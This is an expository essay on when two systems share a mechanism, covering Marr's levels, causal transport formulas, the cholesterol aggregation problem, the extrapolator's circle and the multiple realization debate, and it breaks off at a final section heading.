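# Levels of description and whether two systems share a mechanism

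## What it means for two systems to share a mechanism

Scientists often apply what they learn about one system to another. Pharmacologists test a drug in rats before they give it to people. A researcher who has worked out how one neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) recognises faces will expect a similar network to do it in much the same way. The usual justification is that the two systems share a mechanism. Philosophers of science, neuroscientists and computer scientists have all tried to explain what this means. The main difficulty is that two systems can share a mechanism under one description but not under another.

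A shopkeeper could fairly say that a mechanical cash register and a checkout running on a general-purpose computer work the same way, since both add up the prices and show the total. A programmer could fairly disagree, because the two machines add differently. The register's geared wheels add in tens, column by column, and push the next wheel on by one when a column passes nine. The computer converts the prices to binary (numbers written with only 0 and 1), adds them, and converts the result back to decimal. The two machines also have hardly any parts in common.

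The cash register example comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied sight and whose book *Vision* (1982) gave these fields their usual way of talking about such cases. He also cautioned that cash registers usually add in decimal, whether they are mechanical or electronic, while general-purpose computers do the extra work of converting to binary. So a mechanical register and a simple electronic one may well follow the same procedure and differ only in their parts, and nobody can tell whether they do without looking inside.

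### Variables, grain and intervention

The most exact vocabulary for such comparisons comes from causal modelling. A *variable* is a feature of a system that can take different values, such as the price of an item or the position of a switch. A *causal model* is a set of variables with, for each, a rule that fixes its value from its direct causes, plus chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) takes a gas grill as its example, with three rules and no chance:

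- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). If the gas is connected, the knob is turned to 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is put on, the rules give a high flame and well-done meat. The model leaves out oxygen, on the assumption that there is enough of it. Whether the gas level or the knob directly causes the flame depends on which variables are in the model. If Gas level is left out, the knob becomes a direct cause, because "direct" means only that no other variable in the chosen set comes between.

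An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual rule and leaving every other rule unchanged. If someone pours a little kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame is low regardless of the knob and the igniter. This intervention is written do(Flame = 1). The modeller replaces the rule for Flame with the value 1 and solves the rest. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3 because the intervention changes only the flame and what the flame influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the modern view of an intervention as a suitably independent kind of causal process with no essential tie to human action.

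*Grain* is how finely a description divides a system's states. A coarse grain treats many detailed states as one. Marr's example is a bottle of gas: physicists describe it by temperature, pressure and density, and nobody writes an equation for each particle. A single temperature covers an enormous number of arrangements of the molecules. What physicists do owe is an account of how the two descriptions are, at least in principle, consistent. (Between two causal models the corresponding relation has a name, *causal abstraction*: the coarse model and the detailed one give matching results under matching interventions.)

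### Two senses of "mechanism"

In a causal model, the *mechanism* for a variable is the rule that determines its value. For example, "Flame = Gas level × Igniter" is the mechanism for Flame, and one can write it down without knowing what an igniter is made of.

Philosophers of science usually define a mechanism by its parts, what they do and how they are organized. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their standard example is the signal between nerve cells. One cell releases transmitter molecules, which drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, changing that cell's voltage. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, drifting and binding. The signal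 gets across only because the parts are in the right places and act in the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that later writers loosened the definition to include mechanisms that work only once or serve no purpose, but still required a mechanism to be the mechanism *of* some phenomenon.

Two systems can share a mechanism in one of these senses but not in another. We can describe each till with three variables, Price 1, Price 2 and Total. Both tills follow the same rule, Total = Price 1 + Price 2, so they have the same mechanism for Total in the causal modeller's sense. They don't in the sense used by Machamer and colleagues, because wheels turn in one and transistors switch in the other.

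Even the causal modeller stops agreeing that the mechanical register and the computer share a mechanism once the model includes a variable for the carry. Let Carry be 1 when the units column passes a one to the tens column. In the mechanical register, 37 + 5 sets Carry to 1 and gives 42. If the carry is blocked, which is the intervention do(Carry = 0), the register shows 32. The computer adds in binary, with 37 as 100101 and 5 as 101, so it has no carry from units to tens. The closest equivalent is the carry out of the lowest binary place, and blocking that gives 40. A simple electronic till that adds in decimal does have the variable, and with its carry blocked it would show 32, like the mechanical register.

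Machamer and colleagues would not accept a list of variables and rules as a full account of any of these machines. They call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its inputs, outputs and changes of state, leaving out its activities. But the two senses are closer than this suggests. A later article, *Mechanisms, Types, and Abstractions*, proposes treating a mechanism as an abstraction that relates types of entity and types of activity, structured like a directed graph, the diagram of points and arrows that causal modellers also use. In *Mechanistic Abstraction*, Boone and Piccinini argue that even an ideally complete account of a mechanism leaves out a good deal, because it has to pick out the components and relations that produce the phenomenon in general. Organised parts can therefore be described at a coarser or finer grain, just as variables can. The two senses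 are still worth distinguishing, by speaking of the mechanism *for a variable* in one case and of *organised parts* in the other.

### Marr's three levels

Marr held that one has to understand a device that handles information at three levels. The most abstract concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should not change the total, and buying something and returning it should leave the customer where he started. These conditions do not define addition, although Marr says it is a theorem that they do. A till that took the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices would meet all four, and would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. The conditions do define addition if we also require that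 raising one price by a penny raises the total by a penny. The error does not harm Marr's scheme, but it shows that two devices can share several abstract properties and still do different things.

Marr used the term *computational level* for the description of what a system computes or achieves, and why. This report uses *functional level* from here on, because "computational" misleadingly suggests the steps that a computer goes through, which belong one level down.

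The *algorithmic level* covers the steps a system uses to perform a task and the representations those steps operate on. A representation is a system of symbols that makes certain information easy to get at, usually at the expense of other information. For example, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten when it is written in decimal, and whether it is a power of two when it is written in binary. Multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The choice of steps depends heavily on the choice of symbols, but even one set of symbols usually allows several procedures, and one may be faster while another is less sensitive to small errors in the data.

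The *implementational level* concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the supermarket register, which uses wires and transistors. In Marr's other example, two programmers used Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays a standard unbeatable strategy for noughts and crosses. Philosophers use the term *multiple realization* for cases like these, in which relevantly different underlying kinds produce the same kind of state or process.

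The number of levels is not fixed at three. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had earlier listed four, with an extra step between the algorithm and the hardware that ties the algorithm to particular mechanisms. The loose connection between levels matters more than their number. Hardware favours some algorithms over others but seldom dictates one. The brain, for example, can make many connections with few resources, which favours parallel algorithms. One algorithm can also serve two functions. Subtracting one number from another gives their difference, while subtracting the logarithm of one from the logarithm of the other performs division, with the result in logarithmic form. The steps are the same and only the context determines which function a device performs, so two systems can share an algorithm without sharing a function.

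Because the levels are loosely coupled, a fact about a system may need explaining at one level and not at another. The physical machinery of the eye mostly explains the afterimage you see after looking at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions. Some brain circuit with two stable states must be involved, but few people would be satisfied with an explanation that never mentioned that the drawing fits two different solid cubes.

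A system's errors also tend to show which algorithm it uses. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two procedures, based on the same functional theory, for matching the images from the left and right eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the earlier procedure but does use something like the later one. Similarly, when the carry jams on the tills, the wrong answers 32 and 40 are different kinds of error, which shows that the tills use different procedures even though both give 42 when they work correctly.

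### Levels of abstraction and levels of size

In everyday use, "level" can also rank things by size or by which are parts of which, with molecules at a low level, cells at a higher one and whole animals higher still. Marr's levels don't rank things in either way. Craver distinguishes these uses in *Levels* (2015) and reads Marr's levels as three ways of describing the same system as a whole. For example, a gear is a part of the cash register and smaller than it, whereas the decimal procedure is not a part of the register and has no size.

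Causation also distinguishes levels from sizes. Things of very different sizes often affect each other; Craver's example is a five-millimetre louse on a thirteen-metre whale. But the register's wheels do not cause its procedure, and the procedure does not cause the adding. The turning of the wheels, in that arrangement, is the carrying out of the procedure. An early Betty Crocker cookbook reportedly treated such a relation as causal when it explained that microwaves set the molecules in soup rubbing together and that the friction produces the heat. In fact, the heat consists in the motion of the molecules.

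A finer-grained description does not always describe smaller things. Biologists sometimes explain a pattern by looking at larger things, as when they explain the independent inheritance of traits by the behaviour of whole chromosomes in cell division. A difference in size or material also does not settle whether two systems share an algorithm. Marr made this point when he argued that the difference between brains, which work in parallel, and computers, which work one step at a time, is a difference between algorithms and no reason to think that a computer could not perform the same tasks. He was answering a common objection of his day, that this difference makes brains unlike computers.

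### Three processes that shape a system

Whether two things share a mechanism matters much more for processes that shape a system over time than it does for tills, because people draw conclusions about one such process from another. For example, they argue from what evolution produced in human beings to what training will produce in an artificial neural network.

*Natural selection* changes the make-up of a population. Its members differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some inherited differences affect how many offspring their bearers leave. Variants that help their bearers reproduce become more common. Suppose a tenth of a population carries a variant, offspring simply copy their parent, and carriers leave 1.1 offspring for every one that the others leave. In the next generation the carriers' share is 0.11 out of 1.01, or about 10.9 per cent, though no individual has had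 to change. New variants come from mutation and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, and they do not arise because they would be useful. Chance also changes these shares, especially in small populations. Survivors pass on their genes but, as a rule, not the skills they learned.

*Within-lifetime learning* changes one animal's brain. As far as neuroscientists can tell, it mainly changes the strength of the connections between nerve cells, though connections also grow and disappear. Experience drives these changes through which cells are active together and whether things turn out better or worse than the animal expected, which certain chemical signals in the brain help to register. Neuroscientists have not settled which rules turn experience into stronger or weaker connections, and there may well be several. The changes build on whatever the animal's genes laid down beforehand.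 What the animal learned is lost when it dies unless others imitate it or, in the human case, it leaves words behind.

In a neural network, *gradient descent* adjusts the parameters, the many numbers that determine the network's output for each input. Engineers choose a measure of error, run the network on examples and calculate how the error would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. These slopes together form the gradient. The procedure moves each parameter a little way against its slope, then repeats. For example, with a single parameter *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)², the slope at *w* = 5 is 4. A step size of 0.1 gives a new value of 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and further steps bring it closer to 3. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, so the slopes are estimates. The network keeps only its latest parameters. There is no population of networks, and the examples affect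 the network only by changing its parameters.

Described coarsely, the three look alike, since each changes something bit by bit in ways that tend to improve it by some measure. Described in more detail, they differ, since one changes shares of a population, another changes connections in a brain, and the third changes a list of numbers. Both descriptions are true, as they were of the tills, so we can't say whether the three share a mechanism until we settle two other questions.

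Which level of description matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A shopkeeper who wants correct bills can ignore whether a till calculates in decimal or binary, but a repairer needs to know this to predict what a faulty till will show.

The other question is whether the choice of variables can be more than a matter of taste. Craver's *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) argues that convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type. If convention alone decided this, anyone could make two systems match by describing them coarsely enough, or make them differ by adding detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms takes the milder view that we pick the type according to our interests, but once we have picked it, there is a further fact about whether two things belong to it. That leaves open what, if anything, makes one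 choice of type better than another.

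## Starting from the finding to be carried over

The shopkeeper and the repairer need different descriptions of a till because they want to predict different things. Similarly, how scientists should describe two systems depends on the finding they want to carry from one to the other, so they need to state that finding before they compare the systems. The finding should specify something people can change, an outcome, and how the outcome responds to the change. "This dose lowers a rat's blood pressure by 15 points within an hour" does this, while "the drug works in rats" is too vague. Using a causal finding about one population or system to draw a conclusion about another is called *transport*.

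*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) shows that researchers may need to know less about the new population if they carry over a treatment's effect within each group of patients than if they carry over the outcomes themselves. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a stroke from 10 to 8 per cent in smokers and from 5 to 3 per cent in everyone else. To predict how many treated patients in another town will have a stroke, a doctor has to know how many of them smoke. She doesn't need to know this to predict how much the drug lowers their risk, because the reduction is two percentage points in both groups.

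### The transport formula

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who worked together at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a formal theory of transport in 2011. Their later account, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, starts with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the average effect in Los Angeles will be wrong for New York. The effect at each age may still hold, though, and then the doctors can reweight the Los Angeles results by the ages of New Yorkers:

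P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for probabilities in New York, and Σ_z means adding up over age groups. The first factor comes from the trial, and the second could come from a census. Suppose the treatment cures 60 per cent of younger patients and 30 per cent of older ones. If 70 per cent of Los Angeles patients are young, the cure rate in the trial will be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51 per cent. If only 40 per cent of New York patients are young, the formula gives a New York cure rate of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, without a trial there.

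Demographers have reweighted averages like this for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim explained when it is legitimate. The investigator draws a causal diagram that both populations share, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. She then adds a *selection node* pointing to every variable whose mechanism, including the part due to chance, may differ between the populations. In this example, a selection node points to Age and none points to Outcome.

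When she leaves out a selection node, she assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations. This is a stronger commitment than drawing a node, which only records a suspicion that the mechanism may differ. An investigator who knew nothing about New York would have to put a node on every variable. She could then learn nothing about New York from the trial, and would have to work out the effect from New York data alone.

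The formula holds if investigators have measured z, if the treatment does not affect z, and if z is *S-admissible*. A variable is S-admissible if, once the treatment is set and the variable's value is known, learning which population a person belongs to says nothing more about the outcome. The derivation shows where each condition does its work. Splitting the New York effect by age gives

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x))

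If age is S-admissible, the effect at each age is the same in both cities, so P can replace P\* in the first factor. Since the treatment doesn't change anybody's age, P\*(z | do(x)) equals P\*(z).

Pearl and Bareinboim also describe a variable that fails the test. Suppose the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages, and these skills differ between the two cities. Language skills affect neither treatment nor outcome, but they correlate with age, which does. If the skills differ only because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the average may need adjusting. The recorded data could look the same either way, so the researchers can't choose a formula without knowing which mechanism differs.

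When the treatment does affect z, the weights have to be P\*(z | do(x)), the distribution of z in the target population under the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a biological marker that lies between a treatment and a disease, and cholesterol is one such marker.

### Total cholesterol

A selection node has to point to a variable, so one must choose the variables before placing any selection nodes. The mechanical register and the computer till can share a diagram with no selection nodes only if it leaves out the carry from units to tens, which the computer does not have. Pearl and Bareinboim take the variables as given, and what makes some variables better than others is a separate problem.

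The choice can reverse a conclusion. In a paper of 2004, the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagined researchers who find that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to them, there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, and different diets change the two in different proportions. (Doctors have since come to doubt that raising HDL protects the heart, but the argument needs only two components with opposite effects.)

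In Spirtes and Scheines's model, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is low and the other high. Two people with medium total cholesterol can therefore have very different risks of heart disease: 10 per cent with high HDL and low LDL, and 80 per cent with low HDL and high LDL. The rate in the whole population is about 48 per cent, so setting everyone's total to medium could cut heart disease to a fifth of its former rate or raise it by two thirds. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention *ambiguous*. They point out that a randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would measure the effect of whichever diet or drug the researchers used.

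A numerical example shows how this affects carrying a finding from one population to another. Suppose that in two populations each extra unit of LDL adds 3 points to a person's risk score, each extra unit of HDL subtracts 1, and total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL. People in both populations adopt the same new diet, and their total cholesterol rises by 10 units.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
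| Rise in LDL | 8 | 2 |
| Rise in HDL | 2 | 8 |
| Rise in total cholesterol | 10 | 10 |
| Change in risk from LDL | +24 | +6 |
| Change in risk from HDL | −2 | −8 |
| Change in risk score | +22 | −2 |

Researchers who measured only total cholesterol in population A would conclude that each unit adds 2.2 points of risk. In population B each unit removes 0.2 points, so if they applied their finding there, they would get even the direction wrong. Yet the mechanism for risk is the same in both populations when the model includes LDL and HDL.

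The placement of the selection nodes depends on the choice of variables. If the variables are Diet, Total and Risk, the diet raises the total by 10 in both places, so a selection node points to Risk but not to Total, and the people of A and B appear to respond differently to cholesterol. If LDL and HDL replace Total, selection nodes point to LDL and HDL but not to Risk. The two populations respond differently to the diet but in the same way to cholesterol.

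The finer description also lets the researchers carry the finding over correctly. They combine the rule for risk from population A with the split between LDL and HDL that the diet produces in population B, which gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 8 = −2. This is the version of the formula with weights P\*(z | do(x)), where z is the pair of LDL and HDL levels. It saves a lot of time, because blood tests can measure how a diet changes LDL and HDL within weeks, whereas a trial that waits for heart attacks takes years.

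Other aggregates have the same problem. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) discuss years of education, gross domestic product and calorie intake, which economists and epidemiologists routinely treat as single causes although the components of each may have different effects. They argue that any claim about the effect of such an aggregate assumes some way of dividing a change among the components, and that researchers seldom state this assumption. In a linear model like the one above, the effect of one more unit of the aggregate is Σ_j β_j d_j, where β_j is the effect of component j and d_j is how much that component rises per unit of the aggregate. For population A this is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.2. The coarse finding therefore carries over without further measurement if changes divide among the components in the same way in both populations, or if all the components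 have the same effect per unit. For example, if HDL also added 3 points per unit, a rise of 10 in the total would add 30 points of risk however it was split.

Spirtes and Scheines give a case where the coarse variable is good enough for only one outcome. They change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease is 10, 30 or 80 per cent when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whichever kind makes up the total. Setting the total to medium now has one definite effect on heart disease. But the model also contains another illness that depends on HDL alone, and the chance of that illness is still either 20 or 90 per cent when the total is medium. So a researcher can use total cholesterol to carry over a finding about heart disease but not, in the same people, a finding about the other illness.

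### Two thermostats

The thermostat example shows why a coarser description is often enough and when it isn't, although the cholesterol example might suggest that the finest available description is always the safest.

A thermostat starts the heating by closing a switch. A bimetal thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. They shrink by different amounts as they cool, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and closes the switch. An electronic thermostat measures the temperature with a sensor, and a chip operates the switch. If the variables are Room temperature, Setting and Switch, both devices follow the same rule: the switch is closed whenever the room temperature is below the setting. An engineer who opens a window in January and sees the bimetal thermostat turn on the heating can predict that the electronic one will do the same, without knowing what is inside either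 of them.

Now suppose the power fails. Some gas heaters generate the small current they need from their own pilot flame and can run without mains electricity. A bimetal thermostat connected to such a heater keeps working, since the strip needs no supply. An electronic thermostat that runs off the mains stops working, and its switch stays open. The engineer has to add the variable Mains to describe this. Only the rule for the electronic switch requires the mains to be on, so a selection node has to point to Switch.

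Although the thermostats work differently inside, the finding that a cold room turns on the heating carries over from one to the other as long as the power is on. The finding that the house stays warm in a power cut does not carry over. An engineer who experimented only with the power on would have no evidence of this difference, however often she repeated the experiments, and would need to consider power cuts to learn that the three-variable model was too coarse.

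### The extrapolator's circle

In both examples, we assume that somebody already knows how the second system works. In practice, people study rats because they can't run the same experiments on humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). A toxicologist is justified in carrying a finding from rats to humans only if she knows that the poison acts the same way in both, but if she already knows how it acts in humans, she doesn't need to study rats.

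Steel's solution is that a researcher can know enough about humans to make the comparison without already knowing the answer. He called his method *comparative process tracing*. The researcher first works out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage, then compares the animal with humans only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in ways that matter. She can skip some early stages because an early difference that affects the outcome has to show up later, unless there is a route that bypasses the stage she checks.

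One of his cases is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats at doses that barely affect mice, so toxicologists needed to know which animal humans resemble. Liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive compound that attaches to DNA, and other enzymes neutralise this compound. Mice neutralise it much faster than rats do. Humans are closer to rats in this respect, so the rat is the better guide. Toxicologists can compare livers at this stage using tissue samples, without exposing anyone to aflatoxin.

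The method makes the circle less of a problem but still relies on background knowledge about where two species tend to differ. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory relies on the same kind of knowledge, since the investigator has to decide where to put the selection nodes. They admit that she may have only part of this knowledge, but reply that any careful attempt to infer causes from observational data needs similar judgements. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) offers a statistical method for finding S-admissible sets of variables when nobody can draw the diagram, though the researcher still has to decide what to measure.

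Steel's method also depends on how the researcher describes the stages. Suppose she applies it to the two populations on the new diet and checks cholesterol, the stage between diet and heart disease. Total cholesterol rises by 10 units in both populations, so she will conclude that they match if she measures only that, but she will find a difference if she measures LDL and HDL separately.

### The ladder of abstraction

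In the cholesterol example, researchers could repair the transport by describing the cause in finer detail. Sometimes they need a more abstract description instead. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie discuss such cases in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) as moving up and down a *ladder of abstraction*. The same cause can be described in many ways, from concrete at the bottom of the ladder to general at the top. A causal claim may be true in two places when the cause is described at one level, but true in only one of them when it is described at another.

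Their main example is a nutrition programme for young children in Bangladesh, which the World Bank started in 1995. It copied a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, with advice on nutrition for pregnant women and mothers, extra food where necessary, and regular monitoring of the children. The results disappointed the Bank. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, attribute part of the failure to who controls the food. Mothers in Tamil Nadu decided what food the family bought and how much the children got. In Bangladesh men usually do the shopping and mothers-in-law share out the food, so the programme was advising women who had little say over either.

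"Advising the mother improves the child's nutrition" was therefore true in Tamil Nadu and mostly false in Bangladesh. Rol and Cartwright suggest that "advising the person who distributes the food" may describe a cause that works in both places. This description is coarse because it treats advice to a mother in one country and advice to a mother-in-law in another as the same thing. But it groups people by their role in the household instead of their relation to the child, and adding detail about mothers would not have led to that grouping.

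After restating a finding in more general terms, a planner has to work out what it means in the new place. Knowing that she should advise whoever distributes the food does not tell her who that is. Rol and Cartwright guess that in Mayfair, a wealthy part of London, it is the nanny. A planner can also make the finding too general. "Do something that improves what the children eat" would be good advice in any country, but it would not help anyone design a programme.

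A cause also needs what Rol and Cartwright call *helping factors*. Here the person advised has to understand and believe the advice, she has to care most about the child, the advice must not break a strong family norm, and there must be food to share out. For a thermostat that runs off the mains, the electricity supply is a helping factor. The size of an effect depends on how common such factors are in each place, just as the effect in New York depended on the ages of New Yorkers. Rol and Cartwright therefore expect few social programmes to have the same size of effect in two places, even when the right description of the cause applies to both.

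A charity called Street (UK) ran into this problem when it copied schemes from Poland and elsewhere that lend money to small groups of poor entrepreneurs, who assess one another's plans and are jointly responsible for repayment. Street (UK) began with £1.329 million and expected to help thousands of people, but it helped hundreds. Poor people in Britain could already borrow on credit cards with little scrutiny, and those who started a business often lost their state benefits well before it could support them. Suitable groups were also hard to form. Describing the scheme more abstractly doesn't obviously help here, because several of the conditions that made group lending attractive elsewhere were missing.

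The Bangladesh example has a weakness as evidence for the ladder, because the Bank took notice of household roles only after it had judged the programme a failure. The explanation is also incomplete. According to one of the Bank's reports, many women never received the advice, and the programme had concentrated on weight gain in pregnancy instead of how well nourished the women were. White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, carried out a theory-based evaluation, which checks each step by which a programme is supposed to work. Cartwright (2020), in *Making predictions of programme success more reliable*, recommends writing out such steps in detail for planning and prediction as well as for evaluation. As rules of thumb, Rol and Cartwright advise planners to start from the details of the new place and to consult people from several disciplines who know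 it well, but they accept that neither rule guarantees success.

### Transport with clustered variables

Since 2023 causal modellers have written a good deal about *clustering*, or drawing several variables as a single point in a diagram, but little of this work concerns transport. Much of it is about causal discovery, or working out the diagram from data. Other papers are about whether an effect is *identifiable*, meaning that the diagram and the available data together fix a single value for it. Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, report that an effect identifiable in the clustered diagram is also identifiable in the detailed one, provided that clustering creates no loops. An effect identifiable in the detailed diagram may not be identifiable in the clustered one.

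An invented case shows why. Suppose that income affects both whether people take a drug and whether they subscribe to a health magazine, and that the magazine has no effect on disease. Diet affects disease, and certain genes affect both diet and disease. Nobody has measured income or genes. In the detailed diagram, nothing confounds the drug's effect on disease, so researchers can estimate it by comparing people who take the drug with people who don't. Then they merge magazine and diet into one variable, Lifestyle. In the new diagram, income may affect disease through lifestyle, so they can't simply compare the two groups. Nor can they compare people with the same lifestyle, because among those people income and genes become linked, and genes affect disease. The effect is no longer identifiable, although only the diagram has changed. Nykänen and colleagues work out conditions under which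 effects remain identifiable after clustering.

These results do not make total cholesterol safe to use. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) explains that intervening on a cluster means setting every variable in it. Intervening on a cluster of LDL and HDL is therefore unambiguous because it sets both values, whereas setting total cholesterol fixes only their sum.

*Clustering and Pruning in Causal Data Fusion* (Tabell, Tikka and Karvanen, 2025) comes closer to transport because it covers pooling data from several sources. In one example, one source records whether people add salt to their food and how much salt they eat, and another records salt intake and blood pressure. The paper gives conditions under which researchers can merge variables without changing what the pooled data can establish. It doesn't address how to carry a finding about a total into a population described by that total's components.

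Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, link transport directly to causal abstraction, the matching of a coarse causal model to a detailed one. They say they are the first to do so. Their method looks for a single map from the whole model of the first population to that of the second. Where no exact map exists, they use the best approximate one to calculate a range for the effect in the second population. In all their tests, on simulated data and one ecological data set, the range contained the true effect when they allowed for a large enough difference between the populations. But they assume that both populations have the same variables, causal diagram and interventions, and their map merges no variables, so the level of detail stays the same. The method could compare two populations whose doctors all measure LDL and HDL, or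 two whose doctors all measure total cholesterol, but not a population of the first kind with one of the second.

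## Describing both systems at the same grain

A mismatch of grain is easy to notice when one town's blood tests separate LDL from HDL and another's don't, but harder when someone compares what systems do with how they do it. Philosophers of mind still disagree about whether the best-known argument in this area contains such a mismatch.

### The multiple realization argument

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H₂O. On this *identity theory*, a creature is in pain if and only if it is in one particular kind of brain state, just as something is water if and only if it is H₂O.

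Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that very different creatures seem to feel pain. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to, though an octopus has nothing like a mammal's cortex. An identity theorist has to find a physical and chemical state that all of them share and that occurs in each exactly when it is in pain. She has to do the same for every other kind of mental state, so a single failure would refute the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives Putnam's argument in three steps:

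1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and much of the later dispute is about step 1. Putnam's own theory, *functionalism*, defines a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature cry out, nurse the wound and want relief.

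Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science except basic physics. His example was money, which can be coins, banknotes or sea shells. A physicist could describe money only with a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics contains such a list. If Fodor is right, an economist may be able to apply a finding about prices in a country that uses banknotes to one that uses shells, but the physics of paper and shells will not help her do so.

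### A coarse mind and a fine brain

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded in 1999), Bechtel and Mundale argued that Putnam had described minds coarsely and brains finely. He counted human hunger and octopus hunger as the same state, although people and octopuses eat different things and look for food in different ways. But he counted their brain states as different because the details differed. If he had ignored such details in brains too, he might have found one kind of hunger and one kind of brain activity. If he had attended to them in both minds and brains, he would have found two of each, so either way each mental kind would match one brain kind.

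They supported this by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of the brain in 1909 that researchers still use, studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Researchers who scan people's brains during a task average the results over many people. Averaging would blur the results beyond use if each person's brain did the task in a different place.

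This evidence is weaker than it looks against Putnam, whose argument relied on octopuses. Brodmann's animals were all mammals, and related species tend to have similar brains. Lawrence Shapiro, a critic of Putnam's argument, made this objection in 2008. Bechtel and Mundale's examples compare brain structures that species inherited from a common ancestor, whereas a proper test would look for animals with similar abilities but different brains.

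### Whether a common grain exists

Bechtel and Mundale's diagnosis suggests that anyone comparing two systems should be as strict about differences in what the systems do as about differences in how they do it. This rule works well for the tills, which match in both respects when described coarsely and differ in both when described finely.

The rule is less clear when the two descriptions share no unit. Suppose a psychologist sorts animals' states into "hungry" and "not hungry". A neuroscientist who wants the same grain might sort brain states into two groups, but she could do so in countless ways. If she grouped together all the brain states that make an animal look for food, her groups would match the psychologist's perfectly, because she had copied them. If that counts as a common grain, nobody could ever discover a case of multiple realization. In *What is “the grain problem”?*, a discussion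 on a philosophy blog, one contributor suspects Bechtel and Mundale of wanting to guarantee a unique realization for every psychological property in a similar way.

Bechtel and Mundale would presumably reply that neuroscientists have their own reasons for drawing boundaries, such as the types of cell in an area and the connections between areas. That helps, but they also emphasise that psychological function guides how brain maps are drawn. The more function guides the maps, the less surprising it is that they match psychology.

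The right grain plausibly depends on why one is making the comparison. The IBM 709 used vacuum tubes and the IBM 7090 used transistors. They had the same logical design and ran the same FORTRAN programs, but the 709 was about six times slower. Miłkowski, in *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, goes through five ways of saying what such a machine computes, including the output it gives for each input, the steps it takes, and its connections to printers and other devices. If speed doesn't matter, the two machines do the same thing, but then there is no good reason to treat the difference between tubes and transistors as important. If speed matters, they do different things. In neither case do they do the same thing by relevantly different means. Miłkowski does accept one genuine case of this, an emulator, which is a program that makes one type of processor behave like another.

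Miłkowski concludes that whether a computation is multiply realized depends on the interests of the person asking, though a claim about what a machine does can still be false. As with the thermostats, the right grain of description depends on which finding we want to carry over from one system to the other. A programmer who knows that a program prints the right answer on the 709 can expect the same answer from the 7090, but a program that takes an hour on the 709 should take about ten minutes on the 7090.

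The same goes for hunger. "An animal that hasn't eaten will work for food" may well carry over from rats to octopuses, but "Damage to a certain part of the hypothalamus makes the animal overeat" can't, because octopuses have no hypothalamus. So the common-grain rule is easier to apply when it refers to an outcome. A difference between the systems then counts only if it would change that outcome. Applying the rule still requires some knowledge of the second system, as Steel's comparison of livers did.

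### Corkscrews and Shapiro's dilemma

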